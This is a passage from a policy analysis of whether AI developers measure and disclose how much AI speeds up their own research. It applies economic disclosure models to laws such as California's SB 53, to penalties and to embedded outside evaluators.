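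Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found the same trade-off for firms that can investigate how dangerous their products are. For any given amount of information firms have, mandatory disclosure is better because consumers can use what they are told. But firms learn more when they may keep bad results to themselves, which can make voluntary disclosure better overall. In a working-paper version, Polinsky and Shavell (2006) report that the trade-off disappears if firms must pay for all the harm they cause. Customers who expect full compensation have no reason to care how risky a product is, so a firm neither gains nor loses by telling them. Nobody compensates the public if AI progress moves faster than oversight, so the choice of rule matters for research speedups.

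The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) mainly imposes a duty to report. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must regularly summarise for the state's emergency office "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using its most powerful models internally. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons, unsupervised crimes or a model that escapes control. This definition doesn't cover faster research, so the state would see a speedup figure only if the developer had included it in such an assessment.

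The Act can still require a measurement indirectly. A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so if the framework promises to estimate the developer's speedup, the developer breaks the law by not doing so. This rewards vague frameworks, because a developer that makes no such promise avoids this duty. However, a developer that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

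| Text | Closest requirement | Must a developer measure its research speedup? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of internal-use risk assessments; compliance with its own framework | Only if its own framework promises it |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similar framework and reports | Apparently not |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California, plus a yearly outside audit | Only if its own framework promises it |
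| EU code of practice | Tests of what models can do | No |
| White House accord | Monitoring of models; outside checks on controls | No |

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the signed law, repeats California's wording about "any assessment". From 2028 it also requires a yearly compliance audit by an auditor who can read unredacted documents. The auditor could catch a developer that skipped a promised measurement, but not one that never promised any. New York and California require no such audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The entry for New York relies on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's summary that describes the three states' laws as largely alike and mentions no duty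 to measure research.

The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to committing companies to measure research speedups. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate their models for serious risks, and the capabilities they should consider include automating AI research. But testing what a model can do doesn't measure how much faster the company's research goes.

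The September 2026 White House accord is also voluntary. Companies agree to monitor models' capabilities "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" (quoted in The Western Journal, *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026). An outside auditor or evaluator then checks whether the controls work as intended. The accord sets no single testing method (Business Standard, *US AI accord*).

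### A duty to measure

A duty to measure takes away the option of staying ignorant. If every developer must run a study and outsiders know it, *p* is 1, and in theory unraveling would bring the figures out without a legal duty to publish them. But if half of outsiders were naive, a third of developers would still hide their figures, so a duty to disclose would help. Compliance also has to be nearly complete. If one developer in ten ignored the duty to measure and outsiders couldn't tell which, they would estimate a silent developer's speedup at 1.48x instead of 1x.

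The case for requiring developers to run a study is strongest when the public would benefit from it but the developer wouldn't pay for it. Suppose a study costs $60 million, and is worth $40 million to the developer and $30 million to a government that has to plan for faster AI progress. The study is worth running, but a developer that only had to disclose its results wouldn't run it. A legislator doesn't know these numbers, though, so a duty to run studies would also force developers to run some that aren't worth the money.

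The law would also have to name a method. A common method would make figures comparable, which they aren't now, but methods go out of date. A law written in 2025 might well have prescribed METR's randomised trial, and within a year METR itself called that method unreliable.

Developers can also game any prescribed method while following it exactly. Suppose a developer's capability index rises by 8 points in the first year, then by 12, 16 and 20. Measured against the first year, its pace in the next three years is 1.5x, 2x and 2.5x. Measured against the year before, it is 1.5x, 1.33x and 1.25x, which looks like a slowdown. A developer near a regulatory line would prefer the second comparison and could defend it as more up to date. The result also depends on which models are counted. Anthropic's figure rose from 1.7x to 1.9x when METR included unreleased models.

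A duty to report a single speedup figure can also draw attention away from other questions. Chan and colleagues ask whether automation speeds up AI capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee research that moves faster. A developer could meet the duty without examining either question.

### Penalties for withholding

Dye found that a penalty for hiding a figure can reduce disclosure when the penalty is damages paid to buyers.

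In his model, a fact finder such as an auditor or reporter investigates every silent seller and catches one that withheld information with probability *q*. The seller then pays the buyer *β* times the overpayment, which is the price minus what the buyer would have paid had he known the information. If the seller is a developer, its expected damages are *qβ* times its overvaluation. When *qβ* is below 1, the developer expects to keep part of what it gains by hiding, so it still hides every figure below the value of silence, just as it would if it ignored the damages.

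Investors, however, don't ignore them. Buying a share in a silent developer also buys a possible claim for damages, so they pay more for it. That raises the value of silence and persuades more developers to hide. Jung and Kwon's equation becomes

(1 − *p*) × (*m* − x*) = (1 − *qβ*) × *p* × ∫ *F*(*t*) d*t*, with *t* running from the lowest figure to x*

If *qβ* is 0.5, the threshold rises from 1.67x to 1.77x, the same as if *p* had fallen from 0.75 to 0.6. A higher chance of being caught has the same effect as higher damages, because both make the claim more valuable.

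The result depends on who gets the money and how the penalty grows. The table compares Dye's damages with two other kinds of penalty under the same assumptions.

| Expected penalty for hiding a figure | Lowest figure developers publish | Value of silence to the developer | Average gain from a secret study |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.67x | 1.67x | 0.44x |
| Half the overvaluation, paid to investors | 1.77x | 1.77x | 0.30x |
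| Half the overvaluation, paid to the state | 1.67x | 1.67x | 0.39x |
| A flat 0.5x, paid to the state | 1.26x | 1.76x | 0.26x |
| A flat 1x, paid to the state | 1x | 2x | 0 |

(The value of silence excludes any penalty the developer pays.) A proportional fine paid to the state doesn't move the threshold. A flat fine does, because it exceeds what a developer just below the old threshold would gain by hiding. But each penalty also makes it less worthwhile to measure. In the last row, developers publish every figure they have but gain nothing from having one. Dye's published version of the model allows for this, since sellers can escape liability by never acquiring the information.

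Damages deter hiding once *qβ* exceeds 1, where *q* is the chance that investigators catch a hidden figure and *β* is damages as a multiple of the overvaluation, because expected damages then exceed the gain from hiding. If investigators catch one hidden figure in ten, damages must be more than ten times the overvaluation. Dye notes that investors in securities cases usually recover much less than they lost.

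Dye finds that heavier damages make sellers invest more in improving what they sell, since a better product makes them less likely to have a bad figure to hide. With a bell curve, *p* at 0.75 and *qβ* at 0.5, investment is about 16% higher than without damages. Damages would therefore lead a developer that wants to look fast to put more effort into speeding up its research, which matters to anyone who worries that AI research is moving too fast.

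California caps its civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which is worth 0.001x under the running assumption. Even if the state caught every violation, a penalty of that size would hardly change the threshold. Reputation and the risk of a larger lawsuit are probably stronger deterrents.

### Signing that no figure exists

A developer that stays silent about its measurements never has to lie. A rule could change that by requiring each developer either to publish a speedup figure or to have an executive sign a statement that the company has none. This is weaker than the certificate of ignorance considered earlier, because nobody checks the records in advance, but signing a false statement could bring a penalty.

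Outsiders would assume that a developer that refused to sign was hiding something. A developer with a poor figure would have to publish it or sign falsely, so the flat-fine rows in the table apply. If the expected penalty for a false signature were 0.5x, developers would publish down to 1.26x, and outsiders would value those that signed at 1.76x. No developer would sign falsely if the expected penalty reached 1x, or $1 billion. With a one in ten chance of detection, that would take a fine of $10 billion. Making executives personally liable might deter lying with smaller penalties, because the executive would bear the risk while shareholders received most of the gain.

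If signatures were completely reliable, developers without a figure would be valued at 2x and would be under no pressure to get one. A signed statement is therefore more useful to a regulator that wants to know which developers lack a figure than to one that wants the figures themselves.

The wording would also need care, because an executive who has never seen the staff survey can honestly sign that she knows of no measurement. SB 53 forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A stronger statement would require a search first and would list what the company does have, such as code counts, surveys and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Outsiders could then see how close the company was to having a figure.

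Staff who knew of an omission would need protection if they reported it. SB 53 adds protections for employees responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents", so an engineer who timed her own team's work might not qualify.

### Who has to prove that the speedup is low

A safety rule can impose extra duties once a measurement shows that the speedup is above a threshold, or it can impose them unless a measurement shows that the speedup is below it.

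Suppose safeguards costing $400 million are required above a 2x speedup, and the developer thinks it is equally likely to be above or below that line. Under the first rule, a developer that doesn't measure pays nothing, so measuring adds $200 million to its expected costs. Under the second rule, a developer that doesn't measure pays the full $400 million, so measuring saves it $200 million on average. Switching from the first rule to the second therefore makes a study worth $400 million more to the developer. This difference equals the full cost of the safeguards however likely the developer is to be above the line.

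The rules also have opposite effects on how carefully a developer measures. Suppose each rule requires 95% confidence, and compare a precise study (standard error 0.1x) with an imprecise one (standard error 0.4x).

| True speedup | Rule | Chance that duties apply after a precise study | After a vague study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | Duties if shown to be above 2x | 91% | 19% |
| 2.3x | Duties unless shown to be below 2x | Nearly 100% | 99% |
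| 1.7x | Duties if shown to be above 2x | Almost 0% | 1% |
| 1.7x | Duties unless shown to be below 2x | 9% | 81% |

Under the first rule, a fast developer can usually escape its duties by measuring badly. Under the second, a vague result doesn't help it, and a slow developer has a strong reason to measure well. The second rule in effect makes the regulator as skeptical as the buyer in Milgrom's model.

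The obvious drawback is that developers with small speedups, but weak evidence of this, would pay for safeguards they don't need. This could happen often, since METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and its estimate of the speedup still ranged from 1.3x to 3x. Developers would also look for methods that underestimate their speedups, so someone independent would need to check their work. A developer that was sure it was above the threshold would accept the duties without measuring, so the public would get the safeguards but wouldn't learn how large the speedup was.

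METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report in May and agreed that the risk was very low, but found that the report didn't adequately support that conclusion. A regulator who demanded proof under the second rule would have required better evidence from the company, while one who applied the first rule would have had no grounds to act.

### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator can find out whether a developer has a speedup figure and can also produce one, as METR did at Anthropic. The other remedies are weaker in this respect because they still leave the developer to decide whether to run a study. An evaluator who could only watch would discourage measurement, as anything that makes studies visible does.

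Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced "employee-like access" for METR. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remained off limits. The exclusion of privileged information could matter a great deal for a research speedup, because a developer that wanted to keep an analysis from its evaluators could have its lawyers commission it.

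Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover. Anthropic plans three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, started in that tier. If an evaluator there publishes nothing about a speedup, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic blocked a figure or the evaluator never found one, so Dye's model applies again.

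Visible redactions are better, but how much better depends on how often developers have an innocent reason to redact. Suppose the evaluator always finds the figure, and developers redact 30% of figures to protect real secrets, regardless of what the figures show. A developer with a poor figure can redact it too, and outsiders can't tell why it was redacted. They value a redacted figure at 1.71x, slightly more than silence was worth with no evaluator. If developers redacted only 5% of figures to protect real secrets, the value would be 1.37x. Narrow grounds for redaction therefore matter more than the evaluator's access. A headline speedup is also much harder to defend as a trade secret than the training data behind it.

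Companies and evaluators have argued about these terms. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, another Reuters story, published in the Indian Express, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish as late as 5 October, and that Anthropic's position appeared to have softened by 8 October. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Removing a single number might not count as a major redaction.

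OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

Developers also choose their evaluators, some of which have other business with them. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the two already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators signed an open letter against such ties. The Illinois bill addresses part of the problem for its auditors by barring either side from having a financial interest in the other and barring payment that depends on the result.

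### Estimates from outside

Developers would also have less to hide if outsiders could estimate speedups without their help. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that this is difficult because evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release, and the releases are patchy. Anthropic makes a similar point in *When AI builds itself*, writing that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

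Developers may not disclose more often when outsiders have a better estimate. Dye shows that public information released before a firm decides whether to disclose has no effect on how often it discloses, provided outsiders' uncertainty follows a bell curve both before and after the release. Suppose outsiders start with an estimate of 2x and a standard deviation of 0.58x, and an independent study changes these to 2.2x and 0.4x. The disclosure threshold rises from 1.68x to 1.98x, but 47% of developers are silent in both cases. Outsiders still benefit because their guesses about the silent developers are closer to the truth.

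The outside study also makes the developer's own measurement less valuable. When outsiders expect nobody to measure, a secret study gains a developer 0.23x on average before the outside study and 0.16x after it. Some developers would no longer think a secret study worth the cost.

Raw data from developers would help outsiders more than further analysis of public benchmarks. Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so these scores give another way to estimate the pace of progress. Outsiders would still have to work out how much of that progress came from AI rather than from chips or new ideas.

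### Cost and help to rivals

Cost is a weak objection to an assessment like METR's but a stronger one to a trial. An assessment that takes six people eleven weeks costs about $1.3 million at $20,000 per person per week, plus the time of the company's own specialists. A trial is expensive mainly because participants produce less while they work without AI. Fixed costs are also harder for smaller companies to bear, which is a reason to copy California's revenue threshold.

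The objection about rivals is harder to dismiss, because outsiders can't check a speedup without the information that rivals most want. An assessor needs data on computing power to separate AI's contribution from that of extra chips, but Anthropic lists compute and training information among the things it can't share publicly. One of Reuters' sources likewise said that, in risk assessments generally, companies' secrets can overlap with the facts needed to judge a model.

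A confidential report to a government avoids most of this harm. The California Legislature's list of amendments to SB 53 shows that legislators removed internal-use assessments from the public disclosure requirements and had developers send confidential summaries to the state instead. A regulator then learns what the company has found, but investors and the public learn nothing and have no more reason than before to think that a silent developer has a figure.

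Publishing only an industry average wouldn't fully protect developers either, because there are so few of them. If a government announced that five developers had an average speedup of 2x, the one at 3x could work out that the other four averaged 1.75x. Broad bands, such as below 1.5x, 1.5x to 2x and above 2x, would reveal less to rivals, but they would also bring back some of the vagueness the rules were meant to remove, and a developer at 1.95x could still report that it was below 2x.
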